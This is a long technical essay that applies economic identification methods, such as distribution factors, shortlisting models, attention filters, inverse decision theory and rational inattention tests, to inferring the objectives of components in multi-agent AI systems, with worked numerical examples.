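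Chiappori and Ekeland warn that a convenient formula can hide a failure of identification. In their example, two partners choose leisure and spending, and their preferences have a simple logarithmic form. The data then provide more equations than are needed to determine every parameter. Yet a continuum of other preferences and weights would produce exactly the same behaviour, so even a perfect fit would not distinguish them. Similarly, an engineer who assumes that a component's reward is a weighted sum of clicks and viewing time could get a unique answer only because of that assumption.

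### Changing the balance of power

Economists also look for distribution factors, which are variables that affect a household only by changing its members' bargaining power. Chiappori and Ekeland cite work on labour supply that used divorce laws and the ratio of men to women in the local marriage market. Where these factors favoured women, wives worked less and husbands worked more.

Distribution factors provide a test even if every household faces the same prices. In a couple, such a factor z can affect the demand for a good only by moving the weight μ, so

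effect of z on demand = (effect of μ on demand) × (effect of z on μ).

If we compare two factors, the effect of μ on demand cancels, so the ratio of the factors' effects must be the same for every good. For example, suppose one factor raises spending on clothes by 2 and on leisure by 4. If a second factor raises spending on clothes by 1, it must raise spending on leisure by 2. If it raised spending on leisure by 5 instead, at least one of the factors would be doing something other than shifting a single weight.

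*Does personality affect the allocation of resources within households?* (Fernández, 2023) applied this idea to 1,130 Dutch couples. The analysis let each partner's personality affect their tastes and treated personality differences between partners as distribution factors. The data did not reject the predicted ratios, and women who were more conscientious than their partners received a larger share of the household's resources. This interpretation assumes that the differences do not themselves affect tastes.

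A distribution factor changes the compromise a group chooses without changing its members' preferences. Distribution factors help to test the model and can help to recover its parts, but they do not identify either member's preferences by themselves. Chiappori and Ekeland still need exclusive goods to identify those preferences.

### The exclusion restriction

These methods work because the economist knows what a variable does not affect. For example, Ann's tea does not enter Bob's utility, and divorce law does not change anyone's taste for leisure. The corresponding assumption for components is an exclusion restriction, meaning that a variable affects one component directly and the others only through that component. For instance, a new document given only to the Solver in a question-answering team should affect the Decomposer only if the Decomposer receives the Solver's answers.

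Research on games makes this assumption without requiring efficiency. *Rationalization and Identification of Binary Games with Correlated Types* (Liu, Vuong and Xu, 2018) studies players who each choose between two actions, such as firms deciding whether to enter a market. Each firm's profit depends on observable conditions, its private information and whether its rivals enter.

Without further assumptions, almost any pattern of entry would also fit firms that ignore each other. For every set of market conditions, the analyst can give each firm a fixed profit that doesn't depend on its rivals and produces the observed rates of entry. So the analyst can't tell from the data whether the firms respond to one another, let alone how much a rival's entry reduces their profits.

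The problem can be solved if each firm has its own payoff shifter, such as a cost that affects its profit but not its rivals'. When a rival's costs rise, the rival enters less often, while the profit function of the firm under study stays the same. Any change in that firm's choices therefore shows how much the rival's entry affects its profit.

The stag hunt from Freihaut and Ramponi can illustrate this. The first hunter's record alone gave only 0.89x + 0.11y = 2.58, where x and y are the advantages of stag over hare when the partner hunts stag and when the partner hunts hare. Now suppose an experimenter pays only the partner a bonus for hunting hare, large enough that the partner chooses stag just half the time. With the true values, x = 3 and y = −1, the first hunter's average advantage from stag falls to 1, and the hunter chooses it about 62% of the time. This gives a second equation:

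0.5x + 0.5y = 1.

Solving the equations together gives the true values. Under the rival explanation, x = y = 2.58, the hunter would have kept choosing stag 78% of the time. We no longer need to assume that both hunters have the same payoffs, but the bonus must leave the first hunter's rewards unchanged, and we must know how random that hunter's choices are.

Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They identify both the payoffs and the randomness, up to the choice of a zero point and a unit, without assuming a particular form for either. The proof requires that the shifters be independent of the players' private information, and that the players settle on the same equilibrium whenever conditions are the same. The shifters must also satisfy a rank condition, which means they move the other players' behaviour in enough independent ways to solve for the unknown payoffs.

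### From prices to perturbations

Krishnamurthy shows that the method works without literal prices. The main example is a radar that adapts its signals to whatever it is tracking. An observer flies a drone past it, varies the drone's manoeuvres and records the radar's responses. Mathematically, the manoeuvres take the place of prices and the responses that of purchases. Afriat's theorem requires a known limit on the responses, with terms the experimenter can change.

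A similar test could work for a single component. Suppose a research agent has 9 credits, and a web search costs 1 credit while reading a full document costs 2. Swapping the two charges would change their relative prices. If the agent ran one search and read four documents before the swap, then ran four searches and read one document after it, its choices would contradict each other, as the tea and coffee choices did. Giving the agent 12 credits at the old charges would only change its income. A limit on total compute is closer to an income change, unless it makes one option more expensive relative to another.

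The table extends this analogy to the other economic devices.

| Economic device | Counterpart in an AI system | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Relative price change | Change what one tool costs a component relative to another, or replace an option on its shortlist | The component takes the new terms into account, and its objective stays the same |
| Income change | Raise or lower a component's total compute budget | Extra compute gives the component more options without changing how well it chooses |
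| Exclusive good | Vary an outcome that matters to only one component | The other components' objectives do not depend on that outcome |
| Distribution factor | Change how much a component's vote counts in a joint decision | The new weight changes only how the system combines the votes |
| Player-specific payoff shifter | Change the information or costs of one component's partner | The change reaches the component under study only through the partner's behaviour |

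Giving the component under study new information changes what it expects each option to achieve. This has no close counterpart in price theory, where a price change alters what a buyer can afford. Giving new information to the component's partner is more like a payoff shifter, because the partner then behaves differently and the component has to respond.

Household economists often see only what a family buys in total, so they need exclusive goods, which only one member consumes, to separate each member's preferences. An engineer who has a record of each component's choices can check those choices for contradictions directly. The household methods are useful when outputs merge before anyone can record them, for example when several agents edit one document and only the final version is saved.

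The analogy is weakest where it treats a component as a buyer. A person who spends money on tea has less left for coffee, but a language model need not treat credits as scarce. It may leave half of them unspent, and then the argument about income no longer applies. It may also interpret a high charge as a sign that its designers would prefer it not to use the tool. The charge would then change its objective, whereas a price is supposed to change only the terms of a choice. Economists similarly assume that preferences stay fixed when they suppose that people keep the same tastes after they marry.

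Compute also differs from money because a larger compute budget may let a component compare its options more accurately, whereas a larger income does not make Ann a better judge of tea. If the component's choices then change, it may be pursuing the same objective more competently. When two components influence the same output, giving one of them more compute may also change how much influence each has.

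The collective model's assumption of efficiency is also hard to justify for components. In the stag hunt, both players may keep hunting hare, although both would be better off if they hunted stag together. An observer who assumed efficiency would wrongly conclude that at least one of them does not prefer hunting stag together. Components can end up in the same position if engineers train them separately, or if one has to act without information about what the other will do.

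The results on games allow for inefficient outcomes, but most assume an equilibrium instead. This assumption can also fail, because a selector trained on one proposer's shortlists may not respond well to a new proposer. *Discerning Solution Concepts* (Kashaev and Salcedo, 2014) gives an example in which the predicted effect of a subsidy depends on this assumption. Two firms decide whether to enter a market, and each would profit only if the other stayed out. In equilibrium, one enters, but if both are cautious about what the other will do, neither does. The two accounts can produce exactly the same overall pattern of entry if they use different values for the harm from competition. But they can predict different effects from a subsidy that one firm receives if it enters alone. On the equilibrium account, the subsidy always leaves fewer markets unserved, while on the cautious account it can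 leave more.

Kashaev and Salcedo prove that player-specific variables can also distinguish equilibrium play from several alternatives, including cautious and collusive behaviour. Their proof requires each player's variable to range over all possible values and to affect behaviour only through that player's own payoff. In an AI system, this suggests varying one partner's costs or information widely enough to test how the components respond to each other before inferring their objectives from any assumption about those responses.

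## What does changing a component's available actions reveal?

A language model may ignore a charge for using a tool, but removing the tool prevents the model from using it. When an experimenter removes one of a component's available actions, the action it picks instead can show how it ranks the remaining ones. If several components contribute to the outcome, the experimenter also has to work out which component's ranking the choice reflects.

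### A shortlist of two

In a made-up example, a system chooses among three options, a, b and c. A proposer drops the option it ranks lowest and passes the other two to a selector, which picks its favourite. An observer knows this procedure but sees only the final choice. Each component could rank the three options in six ways, so there are 36 possible pairs of rankings. The proposer's true ranking, from best to worst, is b, a, c, and the selector's is a, b, c.

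The proposer drops c, and the selector picks a. The observer can infer that the proposer did not rank a last, which leaves four of its six possible rankings. Whether the proposer dropped b or c, the selector must prefer a to the option that remained, as it does in three of its six possible rankings. This leaves 4 × 3 = 12 possible pairs of rankings, and watching the same choice again would not reduce that number.

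The experimenter then offers the system two options at a time. The proposer passes both on, because it only has to cut the list to two. The selector picks a over b, a over c, and b over c, which reveals its whole ranking. Four pairs of proposer and selector rankings remain possible, one for each ranking the proposer could still have.

To find out what the proposer dropped, the experimenter offers all three options again but replaces the selector with a known rule that prefers c, then b, then a. The rule picks b. It would have picked c if the proposer had dropped b, so the proposer must have dropped c, which leaves two pairs. Finally, the experimenter allows the proposer to forward only one option. The proposer forwards b, so it must rank b first, and only the true pair remains.

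| Experiment | Final choice | Pairs left | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer all three options | a | 12 | Both components follow the stated procedure and have fixed rankings without ties |
| Offer each pair alone | a, a, b | 4 | The proposer passes on both options, and the selector ranks them as it would on any other shortlist |
| Replace the selector with a known rule | b | 2 | The proposer does not adapt to the new selector |
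| Cut the shortlist to one option | b | 1 | The proposer picks its favourite by the same ranking it uses to drop its worst |

The assumption about pairs is easy to get wrong. *Choice by Rejection* (Bhardwaj and Manocha, 2021) discusses a rule by Borah and Garg in which a person first eliminates the worst option by one ranking and then picks the best of the rest by another. If our proposer eliminated an option even from a pair, only one would reach the selector. The system would choose b over a, a over c, and b over c, which is the proposer's ranking. Suppose an observer mistook this for the selector's ranking. They could explain the choice of a from the full list only by concluding that the proposer had dropped b, which is really its favourite. An observer who knew the rule could catch the mistake, because a proposer that ranked b worst would also drop it from the pair of b and c, and the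 system would choose c instead of b.

An observer who knew that the proposer also shortens pairs could learn the proposer's whole ranking from these choices, but only part of the selector's. The choice of a from the full list shows that the selector prefers a to b. The proposer always eliminates c, so no list of options could show where the selector ranks c.

The proposer might also anticipate what the selector will do. A strategic proposer that ranked b first would have dropped a from the full list, because the selector would then have picked b over c. The choice of a therefore means that a strategic proposer prefers a to b. But when the proposer could send the selector only one option, it sent b. No single ranking fits both results, so these experiments also rule out a proposer that knows the selector's ranking and acts on it.

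An engineer who can log the shortlist needs fewer steps. If the engineer had seen a and b on it, 6 pairs would have remained after the first choice instead of 12, and the engineer would not have needed to replace the selector.

### Two criteria in a fixed order

Economists have studied similar procedures, mostly as a model of how one person decides. *Shortlisting* is an exception: *Shortlisting* (2026) describes collective decisions in which one group draws up the shortlist and the voters who choose from it have their own preferences. The standard model of one person comes from Manzini and Mariotti (2007), in *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice*. They call it the rational shortlist method, and write the choice from a list S as

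max(max(S; P₁); P₂),

where max(S; P) keeps the options in S that no other option in S beats according to P. The criterion P₁ may leave many options unranked, and P₂ decides among those that survive it.

One of their examples is a commuter who compares routes first by traffic and then by length. Route B has less traffic than route C, and the commuter cannot compare the other pairs by traffic. C is the shortest route, followed by A and then B. The commuter chooses A over B because it is shorter, B over C because it has less traffic, and C over A because it is shorter. When all three routes are open, the commuter eliminates C because B has less traffic, then chooses A over B because it is shorter. Kalai and colleagues' method would explain these choices with two rankings, using one or the other for each choice, but here the two criteria always apply in the same order.

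Manzini and Mariotti prove that choices fit this model exactly when they pass two tests:

- **Expansion.** If the person chooses x from each of two lists, the person also chooses x from the combined list.
- **Weak WARP** (a weaker version of the weak axiom of revealed preference). If the person chooses x over y when only those two are available, and again from a longer list, the person never chooses y from a list in between.

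The proposer in our example can fail the expansion test. If it ranked a last, the selector would still pick a from either pair, but the proposer would always drop a from the full list. Under Manzini and Mariotti's model, some option would have to eliminate a, and that option would also eliminate a when only the two were available. If an option wins every pair but loses in the full list, that suggests the proposer can pass on only a limited number of options and isn't only applying a fixed standard.

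Choices that pass both tests may still not show which stage is responsible for them. *Rationalizing Boundedly Rational Choice* (2005), an earlier version of the paper, points out that the commuter's choice of A over B could come from either criterion. A may have less traffic than B, or the two may have equal traffic and A may be shorter. All four choices are the same in both cases, so if the criteria belonged to two components, we could not tell which component favoured A over B.

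### Removing an option that the system did not choose

Even without knowing how a component shortens its list, we can sometimes learn what it prefers by removing an option that it did not choose. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, study a person who picks the best of the options they consider, which may be only some of those available. Let f(T) be the choice from a list T, and Γ(T) the options that the person considers. Masatlioglu and colleagues assume that removing an option the person did not consider leaves the considered options unchanged:

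Γ(T without y) = Γ(T) whenever y is not in Γ(T).

Γ is called an attention filter if removing an option the person had not considered leaves their set of considered options unchanged. So if f(T) = x and removing y from T changes the choice, the person had considered y and prefers x to y. Had they not considered y, they would have faced the same considered options and chosen x again.

Suppose the proposer in our example had ranked b first, then c, then a. It would have dropped a from the full list, and the selector would have picked b. That choice would not show that the selector prefers b to a, because a was not on the shortlist. If the experimenter removes c, both a and b reach the selector, which picks a. The removal rule then correctly implies that c was on the original shortlist and that the selector prefers b to c.

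In an example from Masatlioglu and colleagues, a shopper visits only the first aisle of a supermarket, which holds two products. The store always puts y and z there when it has them, and never puts x beside y. The shopper sometimes buys y when x is also in stock, but never buys x when y is in stock, so they seem to prefer y. When x, y, z and t are all in stock, the shopper buys z. If y sells out, x moves into the first aisle and the shopper buys it. If z also sells out, t takes its place and the shopper buys t. By the removal rule, the shopper prefers z to y and x to z, and therefore x to y.

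A proposer that keeps the top few items by a fixed ranking is an attention filter, but some other ways of shortening a list are not. Suppose t eliminates y and y eliminates x, but t does not eliminate x directly. With all three available, the shortlist contains only t. If the experimenter removes y, x returns to the shortlist even though y was not on it. Using the removal rule here could give the wrong preferences. A cycle in the inferred preferences would show that the assumption was wrong, because an attention filter with a stable ranking can never produce one.

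The assumption can also fail if a missing option is informative. A language model without its usual search tool might infer that the task is a test, or that it should answer from memory. It might then consider options it would otherwise have ignored.

### When consistent choices reveal nothing

We learn nothing from the removal rule when removing options never changes the choice. With the true rankings in our example, the selector picks a from the full list and still picks a after the experimenter removes b or c. All the choices are consistent with a single ranking, a, b, c. They are also consistent with any other ranking if the selector saw only the option it chose each time. *Revealed Attentional Interference* (2026) points out that attention alone can explain any choices if there is no limit on what a person may overlook.

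In *On the Welfare (Ir)Relevance of Two-Stage Models*, Freer and Nosratabadi (2024) measured how much less choices reveal about preferences if people may narrow their options before choosing. In their experiment, 113 students chose among ten ways of receiving 2,400 yen in three instalments. Each student made 20 choices from lists of two to eight plans. If the students considered every plan on each list, their choices revealed on average 63% of the 45 possible comparisons between plans. Under the most informative of four two-stage models, which included the rational shortlist method and limited attention, the choices revealed only 2%, or about one comparison. For the 34% of students whose choices never violated the basic consistency rule, the choices revealed nothing under any of these models.

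When Freer and Nosratabadi added the assumption that each student always considered at least two plans, the models revealed 17% to 21% of comparisons. *Revealed Preference Analysis Under Limited Attention* (2022) defends this kind of assumption because a person who considers only the chosen option compares nothing. We made the same assumption when we used pairs to reveal the selector's ranking. Whether it holds for people is usually a matter of judgment. In an AI system, an engineer can check the log to see how many options reached the selector, although a language model may still overlook some options in its context window.

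### Options that a component sometimes overlooks

A component may overlook an option on some occasions and notice it on others. Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, model a person who notices each option with a fixed probability and picks the best of those they notice. If a selector notices each option independently, the probability that it picks x is

(probability of noticing x) × (probability of overlooking every better option).

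Suppose a selector ranks a above b and b above c, and notices a, b and c with probabilities 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5. It picks a 60% of the time, b 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of the time, and c 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 10% of the time. The remaining 10% of the time, it notices nothing and picks nothing. Removing a raises the shares of b and c to 50% and 25%, both 2.5 times as high as before. Removing c instead does not change the shares of a and b.

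Removing an option therefore affects only the options ranked below it, and raises their shares by the same factor whatever else is on the list. Manzini and Mariotti prove that their model is the only one in which removal works this way. They also prove that choice frequencies identify both the ranking and the probability of noticing each option. In our example, removing a raises c's share but removing c doesn't raise a's, so the selector must prefer a to c. The factor of 2.5 equals 1/(1 − 0.6), so the probability of noticing a is 0.6.

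A selector that evaluates every option but chooses with random error would respond differently. If its odds depended on the exponential of each option's value, as they do for the hunters in the stag hunt, removing c would raise the shares of both a and b. Removing options can therefore help show whether a component chooses a worse option because it overlooked a better one or because it chooses with random error.

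The fixed probabilities may be unrealistic for long lists. *Attention Overload* (2021) assumes only that adding options to the list never raises an existing option's chance of getting attention. Its method requires preferences to stay the same while the list changes, and it does not count a new price or product characteristic as a change to the list. By the same standard, removing one of an AI agent's tools changes the list, but rewriting the tool's description does not, because it changes the option itself.

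### One selector or two decision-makers?

In the shortlist example, the same selector always makes the final choice. In other systems, different components make the whole decision at different times. For instance, a small model might handle short lists and a larger one long lists. *Choice via Dual Ownership* (Bhardwaj and LiCalzi, 2026) studies choices that alternate between two parties in this way, and calls the party that makes a choice its "owner". It begins with a lemma about two lists, one contained in the other. If the option chosen from the longer list is also on the shorter list, but a different option is chosen from the shorter list, then the two lists must have different owners.

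This inference is valid only if the owner can choose from the whole list. When the proposer ranks b, c, a, the system picks b from all three options and a from the pair {a, b}. According to the lemma, these choices had different owners, but the same selector made both. Bhardwaj and LiCalzi also give a five-option example in which a shortlisting procedure picks a different option from each of three nested lists. All three chosen options are on the shortest list, so explaining the choices by owners would require three owners, although the same ranking determines every final choice.

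With three options, shortlisting and alternating owners can produce the same choices. Suppose the system picks a from {a, b}, a from {a, c}, b from {b, c}, and b from the full list. A selector that ranks a, b, c would make these choices if the proposer dropped a from the full list. The same choices would result if one component decided every pair by the ranking a, b, c, and another decided longer lists and ranked b first. Bhardwaj and LiCalzi show that in the second case, the choices fully identify the ranking of the component that decides pairs. We learn only that the other component prefers b to both a and c.

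We can separate these explanations by replacing the component that decides pairs with a known rule that prefers c to b and b to a. The shortlisting system narrows the full list to b and c, and the rule then picks c. In the system with two owners, the other component still picks b from the full list.

### Withdrawing actions from AI agents

Researchers often remove tools or actions from AI agents, but usually to measure how much they contribute to performance, which does not identify the agents' objectives. In *MetaAgent* (2025), a multi-agent system scored lower on a creative-writing test and on difficult science questions when the researchers disabled its tools. In one set of tests, however, Lu and colleagues found that removing the agent they had ranked highest improved the team's success in 83% of settings, by 6.4 points on average.

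*LocalLSTC* (2026) describes a cleaner way to restrict a single component. Its system operates a computer through the graphical interface, using one model to plan actions and another to locate items on the screen. The planner can normally compare up to three proposals and commit to a sequence of actions. One variant limits it to one proposal and one action at a time, while keeping both models and the 100-step limit the same. An experimenter could use this design to study the planner's objective by removing a particular action and recording what the planner does instead.

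Other components may respond to the restriction. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) analyses replacing one agent's action with a null action, which changes what later agents observe. The resulting change in their expected reward is at most the range of that reward multiplied by the total variation distance between the distributions of their observations with and without the action. This distance runs from 0, when the distributions are the same, to 1, when they don't overlap. If the reward runs from 0 to 1 and the distance is 0.2, the expected reward can change by at most 0.2. An agent whose messages never reach the others has no such effect on them.

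A component may also be unable to use some of its actions because its partner never gives it the opportunity. *Long Live the Librarian!* (2026) describes a programming system with a search agent, the Librarian, and an orchestrator that sends it queries. To test the effect of instructing the Librarian only to locate information, the researchers removed this restriction but left its tools unchanged. They also had to edit the orchestrator's instructions, because it would otherwise have kept refusing to send queries that required analysis. Without that edit, an observer might have concluded that the Librarian was not inclined to do analysis, when it had never received a query that required any.

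### Preference or inability?

When an experimenter removes a component's favourite tool, the component may avoid one of the remaining tools because it does not want the result or because it cannot use the tool well. Suppose a research agent loses web search and turns to an archive instead of a database. If it weighs each tool by the chance of success times the value of a successful result, two explanations might be:

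| | Archive | Database | Database after the experimenter fixes its queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers database results but uses the database badly | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 | 0.3 × 1 = 0.30 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.80 |
| Prefers archive results | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 |

Both agents choose the archive at first. If the experimenter adds software that corrects each agent's database queries, the agent that prefers database results switches to the database, while the other keeps using the archive. Each agent has to know that its chance of success has improved, so the experimenter should let it practise before recording its choice. Making an agent use each tool in turn would show how often it succeeds with that tool, but not how much it values the result.

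Researchers can also remove a model's ability to use a tool while leaving the tool available. According to the survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a method called ToolDelete changes a model's parameters so that it can no longer use selected tools well. In a test on a model with 7 billion parameters, deleting 20% of its tools reduced performance with those tools from 75.7 to 28.7, while performance with the other tools barely changed, from 73.1 to 73.3. Such a model could serve as a comparison when an experimenter suspects that an agent is avoiding a tool because it cannot use it. However, the training might also alter the model's objective, which withdrawing the tool is less likely to do.

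An agent can also lack the information it needs to use an action. In *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers* (2026), an agent can move material out of its context window into an archive and recover it later. A dashboard shows the agent what is in its workspace. Over 75 tasks, the full system archived material 69 times and recovered it 105 times. When the researchers removed the dashboard, the agent archived material 255 times but recovered it only 57 times, although both actions were still available. The researchers attribute the drop in recoveries to the agent no longer having the information it needed to decide what to recover, so the drop may not mean that the agent had become less interested in recovering material.

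## What does changing a component's information reveal?

A component's choices depend on both its information and its objective. An experimenter can vary the evidence the component receives, keep its options fixed, and find the point at which its choice changes. That point shows how the component weighs one kind of mistake against another, but only if we also know its beliefs.

### Finding a threshold

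In a made-up example, a detector estimates the probability p that a machine has a fault, and a gate uses the estimate to decide whether to stop the machine. Stopping a healthy machine is a false alarm and costs c₁. Letting a faulty machine run is a miss and costs c₂. The expected cost of stopping is (1 − p)c₁ and the expected cost of not stopping is pc₂, so a gate that minimises expected cost stops the machine when p is at least

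t = c₁ / (c₁ + c₂).

Suppose the detector has reported only 0.05, when the gate let the machine run, and 0.95, when the gate stopped it. The threshold t could lie anywhere between these values, so the ratio of c₁ to c₂ could be anything from 1:19 to 19:1.

An experimenter can narrow this range by replacing the detector's report with chosen values. Suppose the true threshold t is 0.2. The gate stops the machine when the report is 0.5, so t is at most 0.5. The experimenter next tries 0.275, halfway between 0.05 and 0.5, and the gate stops the machine again. Each further value halves the range. After five values, the range runs from 0.191 to 0.219, a width of 0.9/2⁵, or about 0.03. A miss must then be between 3.6 and 4.2 times as bad as a false alarm.

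A range this wide gives a less precise estimate of how much worse one error is than the other when the threshold is near 0 or 1. If t lay between 0.05 and 0.078, a miss could be 12 to 19 times as bad as a false alarm. The method also relies on the gate accepting the substituted reports, and a component that recognises an artificial input as a test may not respond as usual.

### Why clear cases reveal little

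Inferring the costs of mistakes from yes-or-no decisions is called inverse decision theory. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, work out when it succeeds. They begin with four costs, one for each combination of decision and truth, and prove that only one number affects behaviour:

c = (C₁₀ − C₀₀) / (C₁₀ + C₀₁ − C₀₀ − C₁₁).

Here C₁₀ is the cost of acting wrongly, C₀₁ the cost of wrongly failing to act, and C₀₀ and C₁₁ the costs of the two correct decisions. If correct decisions cost nothing, c is the gate's threshold t. Laidlaw and Russell assume that a mistake always costs more than the correct decision and that the decision-maker tries to minimise its costs. Together these assumptions rule out the sign-flipped pair, which here is a gate whose objective is to make mistakes but which reliably fails to make them.

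One of their examples is a government that must decide whether to quarantine a traveller. If a perfectly accurate test shows that the traveller is healthy, nobody would impose a quarantine, whatever they thought about freedom and public health. If the traveller has some symptoms and no test result, people with different priorities may decide differently.

The number of decisions an observer needs depends on how many of them are close calls. Laidlaw and Russell prove that

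log(2/δ) / (p_c ε)

decisions are enough to estimate c to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, where p_c measures how densely the cases cluster around the threshold. If the detector's reports were spread evenly between 0 and 1, p_c would be 1, and about 260 decisions would place the gate's threshold within 0.014 with 95% confidence. The five chosen inputs achieved the same precision. If reports near the threshold were a hundred times rarer, the observer would need about 26,000 decisions. If every case were certain, no number would be enough. Laidlaw and Russell also prove that no other method can need fewer decisions by more than a constant factor.

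An experimenter can create uncertain cases instead of waiting for them. For example, hiding one of the detector's sensors would make some clear cases uncertain.

Uncertain cases also help when the component makes poor use of its evidence. Suppose the machine has two sensors, but the gate uses only the first. When the first sensor reads high, the probability of a fault is 0.9 if the second agrees and 0.3 if it does not. When the first reads low, the probability is 0.4 or 0.1. The gate stops the machine whenever the first sensor reads high. An analyst who uses both sensors would find that the gate stops the machine at 0.3 but not at 0.4, which no threshold can explain. If the second sensor's two readings are equally common, the first sensor alone gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.25, and the gate's behavior fits any threshold between them.

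Laidlaw and Russell show that an observer who knows which evidence a decision-maker ignores can recover its loss function about as easily as an optimal decision-maker's. If the observer doesn't know, the number of decisions their guarantee requires grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, and the guarantee needs a further technical condition. Without that condition, two gates that ignore different sensors and have different loss functions may make identical decisions. Changing one sensor's reading at a time can help distinguish them, because it shows whether the gate responds to that sensor.

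An analyst needs to know something about how the component errs. Laidlaw and Russell prove that even unlimited data cannot identify the costs if the analyst assumes only that the component chooses nearly as well as it could.

The same method can test whether one set of costs governs all of a component's decisions. Laidlaw and Russell suggest estimating a doctor's threshold separately for patients with and without insurance. Likewise, if the gate had a threshold of 0.2 for one type of machine and 0.4 for another, a single cost ratio could not explain both.

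### Belief or objective?

The gate in these experiments receives a probability. Many components instead receive evidence and combine it with a prior belief of their own. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio L, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the machine has a fault than if it does not. The odds of a fault after seeing the evidence are L times the prior odds, so the gate stops the machine when

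L × (prior odds of a fault) ≥ c₁ / c₂.

Suppose the gate switches from letting the machine run to stopping it when L reaches 4. It may be using prior odds of a fault of 1 to 1 and weighting a false alarm four times as heavily as a miss. Or it may be using prior odds of 1 to 4 and weighting both mistakes equally. More experiments with the same decision cannot distinguish these explanations, because both predict the same choice at every value of L.

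A side decision with known stakes can tell them apart. The experimenter has the gate output a bet on whether the machine has a fault, with the same penalty for either mistake. The table shows the value of L at which each gate would switch and the effect of two other changes.

| | Main decision | Odds of a fault double | Experimenter sets the prior odds to even | Side bet with equal penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
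| Even prior odds, false alarms four times worse | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Prior odds of 1 to 4, equal costs | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Doubling the odds of a fault changes both gates' behaviour but does not help us tell them apart. Setting the prior odds to a known value does help, if the gate uses the odds the experimenter gives it. The side bet works only if the gate uses the stated penalties. If the first gate used its own penalty for false alarms instead, it would switch at 4 in the bet too, and we would mistake its objective for a belief.

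Economists face the same difficulty. Caplin (2016) points out in *Measuring and Modeling Attention* that ordinary choice data don't separate what people want from what they perceive.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that extends the idea of the side bet to a whole causal model. In Levine's example, an agent chooses between two treatments, and a hidden variable determines which one works. The experimenter sets this variable to 1 with probability α, tells the agent the value of α, and raises it until the agent switches treatments. If the agent's only goal is to cure the patient and it switches at α = 0.4, it must consider the two treatments equally good at that value. Let x be the cure rate it expects from the first treatment when the variable is 1, and y the rate it expects from the second when the variable is 0. Then 0.4x = 0.6y,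 so x is 1.5 times y.

The theorem's proof repeats this step with many interventions, some of which hide information from the agent. For almost all decision problems of the kind the theorem covers, the switch points of an optimal agent determine every part of its causal model that is relevant to its utility. If the agent is only nearly optimal, the recovered model is approximately right. But the experimenter must know the agent's utility, and the agent's decision must not affect the variables that utility depends on. Levine adds that behaviour can't determine both the model and the goal without further assumptions.

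### Testing choices without knowing what the component perceived

Experimenters often know the true state of the world in each case because they constructed the case. They can therefore record how often a component takes each action in each state, even if they don't know how the component interprets its evidence.

Caplin and Martin (2015), in *A Testable Theory of Imperfect Perception*, show how to use such data. They study a decision-maker who updates beliefs correctly and maximises expected utility, but who may perceive the world imperfectly. Its choices have a simple signature: it could never do better by replacing one action with another on every occasion when it took the first. This condition is called No Improving Action Switches, or NIAS. To write it in symbols, let μ(ω) be the prior probability of state ω and P(a|ω) the probability that the decision-maker takes action a in that state.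 If u(a, ω) is the utility of the action there, then for every action a that it takes and every alternative b,

Σ_ω μ(ω) P(a|ω) u(a, ω) ≥ Σ_ω μ(ω) P(a|ω) u(b, ω).

Suppose half the machines in a test have a fault, and the gate stops 80% of the faulty machines and 30% of the healthy ones. If the gate let the machines it stops run instead, it would avoid the false alarms but add misses, so NIAS requires 0.3c₁ ≤ 0.8c₂. If it stopped the machines it lets run, it would avoid the misses but add false alarms, so NIAS also requires 0.2c₂ ≤ 0.7c₁. The ratio of c₁ to c₂ must therefore lie between 2/7 and 8/3. We can derive these bounds without knowing anything about the signals the gate received.

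A less accurate gate would reveal more about the costs of its two errors. If it stopped 60% of faulty machines and 40% of healthy ones, the ratio of those costs would have to lie between 2/3 and 3/2. A gate that never made a mistake would satisfy NIAS at any positive costs, which is why Laidlaw and Russell's perfectly clear cases reveal nothing about them.

An analyst could degrade a component's information on purpose to identify its objective, but this works only if the component adjusts for how reliable the information now is. A gate that relies on a blurred signal as heavily as it did on the sharp one will stop the wrong machines, and the analyst may attribute these mistakes to how heavily its objective penalizes each kind of error. The test also assumes that the gate's decisions reflect how common faults are.

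### When a component chooses how much to learn

A research agent may read one document or ten before answering, so its information can depend on what is at stake. In *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, Caplin and Dean (2014) ask when mistakes are consistent with a sensible trade-off between the cost and benefit of learning. The analyst doesn't need to know the cost of learning, but the basic version of the test requires knowing the utilities and prior beliefs.

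Their test adds a second condition to NIAS, called No Improving Attention Cycles, or NIAC. Let G(A, π) be the expected payoff in decision problem A when the decision-maker has information π and acts on it as well as possible. For two problems A and B, NIAC requires

G(A, π_A) + G(B, π_B) ≥ G(A, π_B) + G(B, π_A),

where π_A and π_B are the information that the choices in each problem reveal. In words, swapping the information between the problems must not raise the total payoff. For longer lists of problems, no chain of such exchanges may raise it either. Caplin and Dean prove that choices satisfy both NIAS and NIAC exactly when some cost of information explains them.

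In one example, two states are equally likely. In problem A, the right action earns 10 in the first state and 20 in the second. In problem B, it earns 10 in either state. The decision-maker is right two-thirds of the time in A and three-quarters of the time in B, so it learns less when more is at stake. It earns an average of 10 in A and 7½ in B, a total of 17½. Swapping its information between the two problems would raise the total to 17¹¹⁄₁₂, with 11¼ from A and 6⅔ from B.

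No cost of information can explain this. The decision-maker didn't use the better information in A, where it would have earned 1.25 more, so it must have cost at least 1.25 extra. But the decision-maker did use the same information in B, where it earned only 0.83 more, so it can't have cost more than 0.83 extra.

The contradiction depends on the payoffs the analyst assumed. If the decision-maker valued the prize of 20 at somewhere between 5 and 10, its choices would pass both tests. How carefully a component works can therefore be evidence about what it values. If a research agent checks its sources less often when we think the stakes are higher, it may judge the stakes differently than we do, or it may allocate its effort badly.

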